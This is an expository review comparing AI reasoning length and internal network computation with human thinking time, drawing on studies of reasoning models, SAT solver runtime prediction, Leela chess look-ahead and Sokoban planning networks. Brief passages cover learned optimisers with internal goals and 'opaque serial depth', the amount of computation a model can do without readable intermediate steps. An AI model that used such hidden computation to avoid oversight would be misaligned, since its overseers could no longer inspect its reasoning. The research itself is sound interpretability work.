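Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, studied problems with no clear answer. They collected ratings from 25 to 30 people for each of 210 inferences, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual after a highway accident. People took somewhat longer on items they disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.31 between disagreement and average response time. If a model's reasoning length depended only on human disagreement and tracked it perfectly, it would therefore correlate with human response times at 0.31. The eight reasoning models tested also judged the inferences differently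 from people. They seldom gave ratings in the middle of the scale, and when a model rated the same item 30 times, its ratings almost never varied as much as people's did. Even if people and a model both spent longer on an uncertain item, they could be weighing it in different ways.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, propose that the models learned how much to write from their training data, in which harder problems come with longer solutions. To test whether the reasoning affects accuracy, they made GPT-OSS-120B write more, less or no reasoning on six of the seven tasks. Its accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. If a person could skip the thinking and be right just as often, it would be odd to treat their thinking time as the time needed to solve the problem. However, a model that is already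 right almost every time cannot improve by writing more. A model could also write more about hard problems without needing the extra reasoning to solve them.

Vankov and colleagues also found that the model wrote about as many tokens for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, which take people longer. Hu and Wang looked for finer differences by comparing harder and easier sums in four ways (subtraction with addition, carrying with not carrying, three numbers with two, and two digits with one). They used problems written in digits and in words, and tested two models at three settings of reasoning effort. The models wrote more tokens for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. This count ignores the size of the differences, so it is compatible with what Vankov and colleagues found. It also overstates the evidence, because the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote about sums,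 so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times.

People were reliably slower when a sum in digits involved a carry, but not when the sum was in words. GPT-OSS-120B wrote reliably longer reasoning for sums in digits that involved a carry, but the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did not. A program that judged difficulty by the number of digits would not distinguish sums with a carry from sums without one. Either the larger model did something that a carry makes longer, or it had learned from text that people write more when they carry.

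Hu and Wang also describe earlier work on smaller models that developers had trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. The smaller models still wrote long reasoning, but its length matched human times much less well, with an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the originals. If models learned how much to write only by imitating long solutions, the smaller models should have matched human times more closely. The match may also be weaker because small models are worse at telling which problems are hard.

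De Varda and colleagues have not claimed that people and models use the same algorithm. Hu and Wang report that, in replies to critics, they defend the match at the rational level and accept that further evidence is needed. At this level, roughly the top of Marr's three, a system that adapts well to a set of problems will spend more effort where the problems require it, whatever it is made of. Arthur and Davidson also say that their results do not show a shared mechanism. Dujmović (2026), a critic, argues by analogy that birds and cars both take longer to travel greater distances, but timing a car would not show how a bird flies.

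### Success and failure on the same problem

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes differences in difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) does this for three of the seven tasks, mainly the ARC puzzles, for which there were 4,091 human attempts. Across puzzles, the reasoning models wrote more where people took longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared the lengths of successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle.

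People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The ratio of successful to failed length was nearly twice as high for people as for models. One reason may be that some people gave up early while others kept working without success, since the fastest quarter of people's failed attempts had a median of 16 grid edits and the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than their successful ones, even when the attempts were the same length.

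In the human data as a whole, time and success had appeared almost unrelated because two effects nearly cancelled. People solve easy puzzles quickly and often, which makes successful attempts look short, but within any one puzzle successful attempts are longer than failed ones.

The pattern was similar but weaker for judgments about everyday causes. On the ordering problems, correct attempts tended to be longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, but each model had made only five to eight errors, too few to conclude much. Longer attempts do not always help people either. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, people who answered more slowly did better than chance when the rule was realistic but not when it was arbitrary.

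Wang had only one attempt from each model at each puzzle, so the study compares models that solved a puzzle with models that failed it, adjusting for how much each model usually writes. Twenty-five attempts by the same model, as in Arthur's study, would show whether that model writes more when it fails. The human records also didn't identify individuals, so Wang could not distinguish someone who persisted on one puzzle from someone who is slow and careful on all of them.

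An experimenter could also compare problems that match in length and in how often people get them wrong. For example, the statements "Ann is taller than Bea", "Bea is taller than Cat" and "Cat is taller than Dee" could appear in that order or scrambled, followed by the question of whether Ann is taller than Dee. Both versions have the same words and the same answer. If people took longer over the scrambled version without making more errors, and a model wrote more about it, neither problem length nor error rate could explain the match. Repeating this with many kinds of change would show whether models write more for the same reasons that people take longer, or only on the same problems. Correlating the response times of one half of the human participants with those of the other half would show how close a match to expect.

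### Measures inside the network

A token count records how many forward passes a model ran, but not what happened in them. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) examines the numbers computed in a middle layer of the network as it writes. The numbers at each token define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and successive tokens trace a path through it. The paper measures how direct this path is by dividing the straight-line distance from start to end by the distance travelled.

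Length is a confound here as well, because longer random paths tend to be less direct. A path of 100 random steps typically ends about 10 steps from its start, giving a directness of 0.1, and one of 400 steps ends about 20 away, giving 0.05. Harder problems produce longer reasoning, so their paths looked less direct. After Gjølbye and colleagues adjusted for length, harder problems had more direct paths. In programming problems, the typical correlation between difficulty and adjusted directness was 0.41 for reasoning models and about zero for similar models without reasoning training. Reasoning models therefore seem to do more than run the same process for longer on hard problems, but nobody has compared these paths with people's response times.

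For models that write no reasoning, researchers have compared human response times with measures from a single forward pass. The most common measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the next word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, found that reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal, so each halving of a word's probability adds about the same amount of time.

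Language models that were better at predicting the next word at first also gave better predictions of reading times, as Davidson notes, but the largest models do worse. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, attribute this to memorisation. A large model is trained on far more text than any person reads, so it may assign a high probability to a name that slows a reader down.

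For decisions, researchers can compare human response times with the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most likely answers. Davidson cites a study of logical reasoning in which this gap was larger on items that people answered faster. The gap measures how certain the model is at the end of the forward pass. It is similar to the difference between two options' values, which sets the drift rate in the drift-diffusion model.

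Researchers can also track which answer a network favours at different layers by applying its last step to the numbers from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. Asked for the capital of Illinois, a network of 32 layers might favour Chicago at layer 18 and Springfield from layer 25 onwards, while for the capital of France it might favour Paris from layer 15. Researchers can then use the layer at which the answer settles as a stand-in for decision time. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) found in *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* that measures of this kind improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times compared with using the final probabilities alone. In some problems with a tempting wrong answer, the networks favoured that answer in earlier layers before changing to the right one.

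Comparing the layer where an answer settles with human response times is odd, because a forward pass takes the same time whether the answer settles at layer 15 or layer 25. A network might settle late on difficult questions because it compares candidates one after another, or because rarer facts are available only in later layers. The middle layers also never had to produce an answer during training, so reading one from them can misrepresent what the network has computed by then.

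## Can thinking time be predicted without doing the thinking?

A chess player sees that her queen can take a pawn and checks whether Black could then trap the queen. She finds that the queen can escape, and takes the pawn after 8 seconds. In another position, which differs only in the square of one black pawn, she finds that she would lose the queen, so she looks for another move and plays it after 40 seconds. A network that correctly predicts both times must compute something that depends on whether Black can trap the queen, which is what the player had to work out.

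This example contains the main argument that nobody can predict thinking time without doing the thinking. Deliberation causes the thinking time, so the time depends on which moves the player considered, what she found out about each one, and when she was satisfied. Knowing where her deliberation ended is enough to predict her move, but predicting her time perfectly also requires knowing how much work it took to get there. Stored answers would not help much, because most positions after the opening have never occurred before. A perfect predictor would therefore have to work out how her deliberation would go in each new position, and the obvious way to do that is to go through the same deliberation.

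Most of this seems right, but the last step of the argument is doubtful, because a network might detect that the queen is in danger without following the player's steps. Real predictors are also far from perfect, so an argument about perfect prediction may not apply to them.

### Predicting people and reasoning like them

The same argument appears in writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning one that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on a goal it represents internally. They suggest that training on human behaviour makes this more likely, since people often act as optimisers. They write, without offering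 proof, that predicting what people do might require "instantiating a process similar to human judgment".

They also have a simple model of when a network would do better to search for answers itself than to rely on rules it learned in training. They measure the work in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. The work that goes into each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x,

where P is the total work done by training, N is the number of situations that each need their own answer, x is the work the network does itself when it meets a situation, and f(x) is the training needed to produce a network that can do that much. Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a network that searches for 10 bits costs 500 bits to train. With 10 situations, learned rules alone supply 100 bits for each and the searching network only 60. With 1,000 situations, the rules supply 1 bit each and the searching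 network 10.5.

The model assumes that nothing learned about one situation helps with another. Chess positions have a lot in common, so their number, far more than 1,000, is weaker evidence for search than it would otherwise be. Hubinger and colleagues also expect training that penalises long computations to favour learned rules over search. A single forward pass limits computation even more strictly than such a penalty does.

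Other alignment writers describe language models as simulators. In their account, training on text gives a network something like the laws of physics for text, a rule for what comes next in any situation. The network can write characters who have goals and make plans without having goals of its own. This account fits a language model that writes a character's reasoning one word at a time, since each word changes the situation for the next. It fits a chess clock predictor less well, because the predictor outputs a single time in seconds without stepping through a player's thoughts.

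Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes both descriptions in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone listing products of primes can write "8051, 83, 97" after one multiplication, but a network must factor 8051 to predict the numbers that follow it. Predicting errors also differs from making them. An actress who knows a man well enough to foresee his mistakes can play them on stage without being prone to them. Similarly, a network could predict that a beginner will think for 20 seconds and then lose a queen, without itself overlooking the threat.

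Yudkowsky holds that a good enough predictor has to model the thoughts behind the text, but he would be surprised if it came to think as people do, because its task is different and harder. His position therefore supports only part of the argument about thinking time. The predictor may need to know a lot about the player's deliberation without having to deliberate in the same way.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic argues that knowing what a training objective rewards in principle doesn't help much in predicting what a particular network will do, since networks have limited size and a particular structure. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that if a language model is only a predictor of the next word, then people are only predictors of what they will sense next. In Marr's terms, such descriptions belong to the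 top level, which doesn't specify the algorithm.

Another commenter accepts that one can predict things without simulating them, but adds that the more a prediction reveals about its subject, the more it must contain something equivalent to a simulation. A thinking time reveals fairly little, because it is a single number and many different deliberations could take 12 seconds. A network would need much more information about a player to list, in order, the moves she considered.

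### A program that defies its own forecast

An argument from computer science seems to prove that a program's running time can't be predicted without running it. Suppose a checker can read any program and report, within 10,000 steps, whether the program will stop within a million steps. A programmer can then write a second program, called Contrary, that gives its own text to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker reports. (Programs can contain a copy of their own text, by a well-known trick.) If the checker reports "yes", Contrary counts to two million before it stops, so the report is wrong. If the checker reports "no", Contrary stops at once, after little more than 10,000 steps, so the report is wrong again.

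The construction makes any checker that finishes comfortably within the million steps wrong about some program, so a checker that is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as running the program would. This reasoning is the core of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. If a person's thinking were like an arbitrary program, the only reliable way to know how long she would think would be to run her thinking, or something that takes as long.

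But the theorem is about checkers that must be right about every possible program, including ones written to defeat them. Contrary makes the checker's forecast wrong by reading it first and then doing something else. Chess players don't see a prediction of their thinking time before they move, and would have no reason to defy it if they did. A margin of error would not save the checker, since Contrary could count to a billion, but allowing the checker to be wrong about a few strange programs would. The theorem does not establish how often a fast checker must fail on the programs people actually write, and a trained network only has to do well on average, for one kind of deliberator in typical positions.

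Some programs also have running times that are easy to calculate. A simple chess program might examine every sequence of four moves. With 30 legal moves each time, it reaches 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions, which we can calculate without examining any of them. Most engines stop examining a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move they have already found. If they happen to examine the best moves first, they need only 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions. Their running time therefore depends on what they find and when.

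People resemble a program whose stopping point depends on what it finds. This makes their thinking times harder to predict exactly, but a good estimate may still be possible. In a game like chess, the search will tend to end early when one move is clearly best, and a predictor may be able to recognise many such positions.

### What squared error rewards

Allie's training rewarded it for predicting the average time, as the children's sums showed. Let x be everything the network receives as input, T the time a player actually took, m(x) the average time of all players with that input, and f(x) the network's prediction. The average squared error then has two parts:

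average of (T − f(x))² = average of (T − m(x))² + average of (m(x) − f(x))².

The last term is the network's own error, which more training can reduce. The term before it is the variation between players whose inputs to the network are the same. No network can reduce this variation without more information.

Allie's predictions had a correlation of 0.697 with human times, so they account for about 49% of the variation in thinking times (0.697² ≈ 0.486). The correlation alone doesn't show how much of the remaining 51% a better network could predict from the same input. If it could predict none of it, Allie has learned everything there is to learn about the average time. If only 10% of the total variation is unpredictable, a better network could reach a correlation of 0.95.

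One could estimate the limit on prediction by giving pairs of players with the same rating the same position and preceding moves. Suppose thinking times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and so a variance of 100. The average squared difference between two players in the same situation is twice the variance that the input cannot explain. If the players typically differ by 10.1 seconds, that variance is 10.1² / 2 = 51, and Allie is already at the limit. If they typically differ by 4.5 seconds, it is about 10, and a better network could explain another 41. Recorded games seldom repeat positions after the opening, so a fair test would need an experiment.

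A network that receives the clock as input can predict some of the variation in thinking time that Allie can't, such as the effect of having little time left. Other causes, such as a distraction or a memory of a similar game, would be hard to include in any input.

The formula also shows that a perfect simulation of a player could predict her time poorly. Imagine an exact copy of a player that thinks as she does but has its own chance variations, such as which move comes to mind first. If the whole 51% were variation of that kind, the copy's time would differ from hers by an average squared error of 2 × 51 = 102, which is worse than the error of 100 from predicting the overall average for every move. Averaging the times of ten such copies would reduce the error to about 56, still above the 51 that a network could reach by predicting the copies' average time directly. Training on squared error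 therefore rewards a network for estimating how long such players take on average, not for imitating one player's deliberation, and there may be ways to make that estimate with less computation than simulating many players.

### Forecasting a solver

Researchers have long predicted the search times of computer programs. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a program receives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must decide whether any assignment of values meets all of them. A hundred variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. One common kind of solver sets one variable at a time, works out the consequences, and undoes earlier choices when it reaches a contradiction. This search counts as deliberation in the sense used here.

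Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, trained models to predict the running times of 11 programs for SAT and two other kinds of hard problem. On a mixture of problems from SAT competitions, the solver Minisat took anywhere from a fraction of a second to the one-hour limit, a range of almost six orders of magnitude. For problems outside its training data, the best model's predictions were typically within a factor of three of the actual time.

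For a set of problems from IBM, predictions of the solver's running time based only on the numbers of variables and conditions were typically wrong by a factor of about 13. A larger set of quickly computed features reduced this to about 1.8. These features took an average of 11 seconds to calculate, while the solver ran for an average of 834 seconds. Since the forecast took only a small fraction of the time the search took, it cannot have included the whole search.

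Some of the quickly computed features come from running a solver for a short time. The researchers ran several programs for two seconds each and recorded, for example, how quickly they made progress. Other features describe the problem without any search, such as how many variables each condition contains, so the short runs alone cannot explain the improvement over simple counts. Hutter and colleagues also note that a short run of one kind of program often helps to predict how long another kind will take. For example, programs that start with a complete guess and change one variable at a time help to predict the time of solvers that build up an assignment step by step. The two kinds of program go through different steps, so the short runs must be measuring something about how hard the problem is.

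A method Donald Knuth proposed in the 1970s estimates the size of a search without carrying it out. It follows one random path through the tree of possibilities and multiplies the number of options at each fork. A path that meets 3 options, then 2, then 4 gives an estimate of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 endpoints. A single estimate may be far off, but the average over many random paths approaches the true number. Hutter and colleagues found such estimates very useful for some solvers.

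Predicted times were accurate enough to be useful. A program called SATzilla predicts how long each of several solvers would take on a problem, then runs the one with the shortest predicted time. It won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions, although its predictions at the time were accurate only to within about a factor of ten. According to *GraphBench* (2025), leading methods for predicting solver performance still rely on hand-designed features, including some from short solver runs, although some researchers now train neural networks directly on a graph of the problem.

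These results refute the general claim that predicting how long a deliberation will take requires going through it. One can even forecast that a problem will be slow to solve without learning whether it has a solution. But the forecasts are approximate, and Hutter and colleagues tested them on new problems from the same collections they had used for training. A solver is also easier to study than a person, because researchers can run it thousands of times, it has no memories of earlier problems, and the forecaster can see everything it receives.

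### Forecasting an exam

Test developers need to predict how long people will take to answer questions so that they know how many fit into an exam. In a 2024 contest run by Victoria Yaneva and colleagues, teams received several hundred multiple-choice questions from past versions of the US medical licensing examination. Using only the text of each question and its answers, they had to predict its difficulty and the average time candidates spent on it. The best entries predicted time clearly better than simply guessing the average for every question, but they did hardly better than that on difficulty.

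As with the reasoning problems, reading time at least partly explains how a program could predict the time but not the difficulty. Counting the words in a patient's history requires no medical knowledge. Chess has no text to read, but it may have similar cues. For example, players take longer in the middle of the game than in a simple endgame, and a network can tell the two apart by counting pieces. A program can therefore predict time well from parts of the process that have little to do with the reasoning.

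### Four things a clock predictor might compute

A chess network that predicts thinking times could be doing one of at least four things, or some mixture of them.

It might use surface cues, such as the number of pieces and possible captures, whether a player has just lost a piece, and the time left. It would then work like the estimator that predicted the time for 47 × 36 from the number of digits.

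A network might predict thinking time by estimating how difficult a position is. If it also predicts moves, as Allie does, it can base this estimate on its move probabilities, which show how divided players are. Players will probably choose quickly if one move has a probability of 95% and take longer if four moves have 25% each. Entropy measures this division. It is 2 bits for the four equal moves and about 0.3 bits if one move has 95% and another has 5%. The network could calculate entropy without following any line of play.

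A model might run a shortened search of a few promising moves and replies, then use the result to estimate how long a person would need. The SAT forecasts use two-second solver runs in the same way.

Or it might contain a model of the player's deliberation, which represents which moves she would consider, what she would notice about each one and when she would stop. Unlike a shortened search, which evaluates the position itself, this model would predict what she would believe about the position and what she would miss.

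All four could make nearly the same predictions in familiar positions, so experiments need other conditions to tell them apart. The table gives three tests. The new time control gives each player one minute for the game plus 30 seconds after every move. Early in such a game, the clock shows little time, as it does when players hurry in ordinary blitz games, but players don't need to hurry because they are about to get 30 more seconds. In the last test, researchers change the numbers inside the network that encode the danger to the queen, if they can find them.

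| What the network computes | Unfamiliar positions | One minute plus 30 seconds a move | Changing the numbers inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Predicts the same time for the two queen positions, because they look alike | Predicts hurried moves, because the clock is low | Nothing encodes the danger to the queen, so there is nothing to change |
| Estimate of difficulty | Predicts well if the new positions still divide players in recognisable ways | Ranks positions correctly but gets the overall pace wrong | Raising one number for difficulty lengthens the predicted time, whatever the reason for the difficulty |
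| Shortened search | Separates the two queen positions if the danger is only a few moves deep | Ranks positions correctly but gets the overall pace wrong | Removing the reply that traps the queen changes both the predicted time and the move the network prefers |
| Model of the player's deliberation | Separates the queen positions for strong players, but not for beginners who would miss the danger | Predicts longer thought, mostly where more thought would help | Making the modelled player miss the danger changes the predicted time but not the network's own evaluation |

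The first test is hard to interpret without the others. A network trained on players of all ratings might learn that beginners move fast in positions where experts hesitate, without representing what either group sees. The pair of queen positions is more informative if the danger depends on a pattern that is rare in the training games, because the network then can't rely as much on similar positions.

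Changing the time control tests whether a network represents Russek's trade-off between the benefit of thinking and the drawback of using time. A network that does could apply the trade-off to a new time control, while one that has only learned typical paces could not. The test would not provide evidence if the network's input left out the time added per move, because the network could not respond to it. The test also assumes that players adjust well to the new rule, which an experimenter would have to check with real games.

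Changing numbers inside the network is the most direct test, but researchers need to know where the network stores the information. If they change the wrong numbers, they learn nothing from an unchanged prediction. Researchers have developed ways to find such numbers in game-playing networks, and those methods could be applied to a clock predictor.

### How much search fits in one pass

We cannot tell from the table which of the four computations would fit in a single forward pass. Part of a chess search can be done in parallel, and part is sequential. Suppose a network considers three moves, three replies to each move and three answers to each reply. A person who spent 2 seconds on each of these 27 lines would need 54 seconds. A network with enough capacity could evaluate all 27 final positions at once. It would then need only three rounds of comparison to pick the best answer to each reply,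 the strongest reply to each move, and finally the best move. The number of lines it can evaluate at once depends on how much it can compute in parallel, and the number of rounds it can complete depends on its number of layers.

A network can sometimes predict when a chess player will stop thinking without checking her ideas in order. Suppose she checks them one at a time, takes 3 seconds over each, and plays the first one that survives. A network could check five ideas at once and count how many come before the first good one. If the fourth is the first to survive, it predicts 12 seconds. It makes the same checks as the player but not in the same order, so it would not be a process-level model of her. This shortcut fails when one check leads to the next. If she thinks of capturing a knight only after discovering that it guards the key square, the network cannot examine the capture as her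 next idea until it has found out about the knight.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a way to measure how much room a network has for such dependent steps. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a network can do without producing intermediate steps that people can read. They calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models and published a program that does the same for any neural network, so researchers could apply it to a chess predictor. The result limits how much the network could compute in sequence, but doesn't show how much of that capacity it uses after training.

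*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that for serial tasks, in which each step needs the one before, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens. It also finds that meaningless extra tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. That fits an experiment in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, in which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 answered competition maths problems without written working. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when a string of filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer gave it more parallel computation but no new information.

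These theorems are about getting the right answer to a serial task. Predicting how long someone else will take to do the task may require less computation, as the SAT forecasts show.

Measurements of language models suggest that a single pass can do more than form a quick impression. In Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, published in December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how long people would need for the maths problems that models solve half the time without written steps. For Opus 4.5, his estimate was about three and a half minutes. The model need not carry out all the steps a person would take in that time, since it may recall a method or combine steps in parallel. The human times are also estimates, because Greenblatt got them by asking Opus 4.5 how long a typical participant in an American maths competition would need.

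*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited three smaller models to 32 tokens on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and school science, and they still got 68–95% right. The paper notes that 32 tokens allow up to 32 passes through the model, so the limit doesn't strictly test what a model can do in one pass. These questions also depend more on knowledge than on long chains of steps, so the results are better evidence about recognising a type of position than about searching it.

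A model that reasons in writing might in principle encode from the start how long its reasoning will be. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this on 12 sets of problems by training small additions to the network to predict the coming words, the final answer and the length of the reasoning from the model's internal numbers. It found no global plan. If that is right, the length of a model's reasoning is largely determined as the reasoning proceeds. An outside predictor might still estimate that length from the problem, as SATzilla does for solvers that do not forecast their own running times.

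The chess predictors are much smaller than Opus 4.5. ChessMimic's thinking-time network has eight layers, and three moves of look-ahead with three rounds of comparison could use up most of them. But most blitz moves take people less than five seconds, and the search behind such a move may be small enough to fit in those layers. When a player spends several minutes following one idea to the next, a small network would more plausibly rely on an estimate of difficulty, which might reflect that the position is hard without including what she will find.

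## Do networks trained on games look ahead internally?

The number of layers limits how much look-ahead fits into one forward pass, but this limit doesn't show whether a trained network looks ahead at all. To find out, researchers have examined the values that the layers compute before the output in networks that play chess and in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In both cases, they found signs of moves several steps ahead.

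### Reading and replacing the numbers inside

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one quantity from a network's internal numbers. For example, to test whether a chess network represents the danger that Black will trap the queen, they run the network on thousands of positions, save the numbers from one of its layers, and label each position according to whether the queen is in danger. They train the probe to predict the label from the numbers. If it succeeds on new positions, the layer contains the information in a form that a simple model can read. But the probe might have learned to work out the danger itself, so researchers usually compare it with a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights, or directly on the board position.

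Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, since the network might never use it. Patching tests whether the network uses it. Researchers run the network on two positions that differ in one detail, such as the square of a black pawn. They then repeat the first run, but replace the numbers at one place in the network with those from the second run and let the rest of the pass continue. If the output changes, it depends on something stored at that place. In a cruder version, called ablation, researchers set the numbers to zero.

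They often measure the effect as a reduction in the log odds of the right move. A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Reducing the log odds by 1 divides the odds by about 2.7, which lowers the probability to 27%.

### The square of a future move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies both methods to Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. The full engine searches through many positions before each move, but the study covers only its policy network, which gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. This network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess without any search.

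The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could guess where it might store a future move. For a rook move to h4, the numbers for h4 are a natural place.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and removed those that a much smaller network found easy, because these probably need no look-ahead. They also removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those in which the opponent had no obvious reply. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

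For each puzzle, a program looked for a small change to the board that made Leela's preferred move much less likely but hardly affected the small network. The researchers then replaced Leela's internal numbers with those from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, doing this for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, averaged only 0.55, which lowers 50% to 37%.

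The important square was the one that differed between the two boards in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6, where the knight has to go now, in the late layers. The researchers traced part of this shift to a single attention head, one of 360 components that move information between squares. A head computes 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight that connects the third move's square to the first move's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had much less effect.

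A probe could also predict the square of the third move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in such positions, but the selected puzzles are unusual. All are hard ones that Leela solves, and 83% begin with a move to a square where the opponent immediately captures. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they tested only one line of play at a time, whereas deliberation also requires comparing options.

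Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which it gave a probability of about 50% each. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs where the two lines lead. The fifth move also affected the output in most types of puzzle, while the seventh seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

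Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might have learned that a certain arrangement of knight, pawn and rook wins, and stored the rook's move as part of the pattern. But the same attention head links the first move to the third, fifth or seventh when the moves have a similar arrangement, which is evidence against a large collection of separate patterns. Under either explanation, the network represents particular future moves and its choice depends on them, which an estimate from surface cues would not require.

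Leela's training makes these results relevant to thinking times. Its developers trained the policy network to match how often a look-ahead search had tried each move. Leela therefore learned to predict the outcome of another system's deliberation, and it developed some look-ahead of its own. This supports part of the argument that predicting deliberation takes something like deliberation. But Leela learned to match a very strong searcher's preferences among moves, and never had to predict how long a search would last.

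### Solutions that the output ignores

A network can also find a good line and play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a preferred move from every layer of Leela by skipping the layers after it. The moves preferred by the first layers were very weak, and most of the gain in strength came in the last four layers. In many puzzles, however, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

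They selected puzzles much as Jenner's team had and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten ones end in checkmate. Patching gave much the same pattern as in the solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe still predicted the third move correctly up to 79% of the time. The network therefore seems to look ahead in these positions without the result determining its move.

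The winning line gave up material in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers shift probability towards safer moves. When they altered the numbers in layer 13 to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also failed some puzzles it had solved before, but far fewer.

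These results matter for any attempt to explain a network by finding an algorithm inside it. A network that predicts thinking time could represent the line of moves that makes a player hesitate, but still calculate its prediction from the clock and the piece count. Researchers would have to show that the predicted time depends on that representation.

### A network that paces

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a network for this game that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. It keeps its internal state from one step to the next and runs its three layers three times before each step, so it does more computation on the same position if the player stands still. Leela, in contrast, does one fixed pass.

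Developers train the network by reward alone, without giving it the rules or a search procedure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the network's activations, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. When these predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

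To test whether the network follows these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short path and a longer one, then changed the network's internal numbers so that the probes would read the longer path. When they made this change in the last layer, the player took the longer path and solved the level 99% of the time, compared with 28% for changes in random directions. In a second set of levels, where a box had to take the longer path, the figures were 81% and 4%. The plan also improved with time. After the researchers made the player wait five steps, the routes they read from the network matched the player's later moves more closely.

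Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans, which predicted more than 90% of box movements up to 50 steps ahead. Making the network wait six steps at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions, mainly by keeping the network from pushing the first box too soon.

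The network sometimes moves the player in a circle without touching a box, although every step loses 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 such loops and concluded that most of them give the network time to finish its plan. Loops usually start in the first five steps, when a mistake does the most damage. At the start of a loop, the plan's match with the player's later moves scores 51 out of 100, compared with 68 at similar moments without a loop. During the loop, the plan improves about 60% faster. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with waiting steps, the player usually went on to take the same path as before. When they trained new networks that could wait for a smaller penalty than taking a step, waiting replaced many of the loops.

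A loop of four steps loses the network 0.4 points, and solving a level earns it 10. If the extra computation raises the chance of solving the level from 60% to 65%, the expected gain is 0.5 points, which is more than the loss. If the chance only rises from 95% to 96%, the expected gain is 0.1 points, which is less. Training on reward can therefore teach the network to pause when its plan is poor. Russek and colleagues studied the same trade-off in chess players. The time before the first push in a level is a real response time, unlike the seconds that a clock predictor outputs, because it depends partly on how much computation the network still needs.

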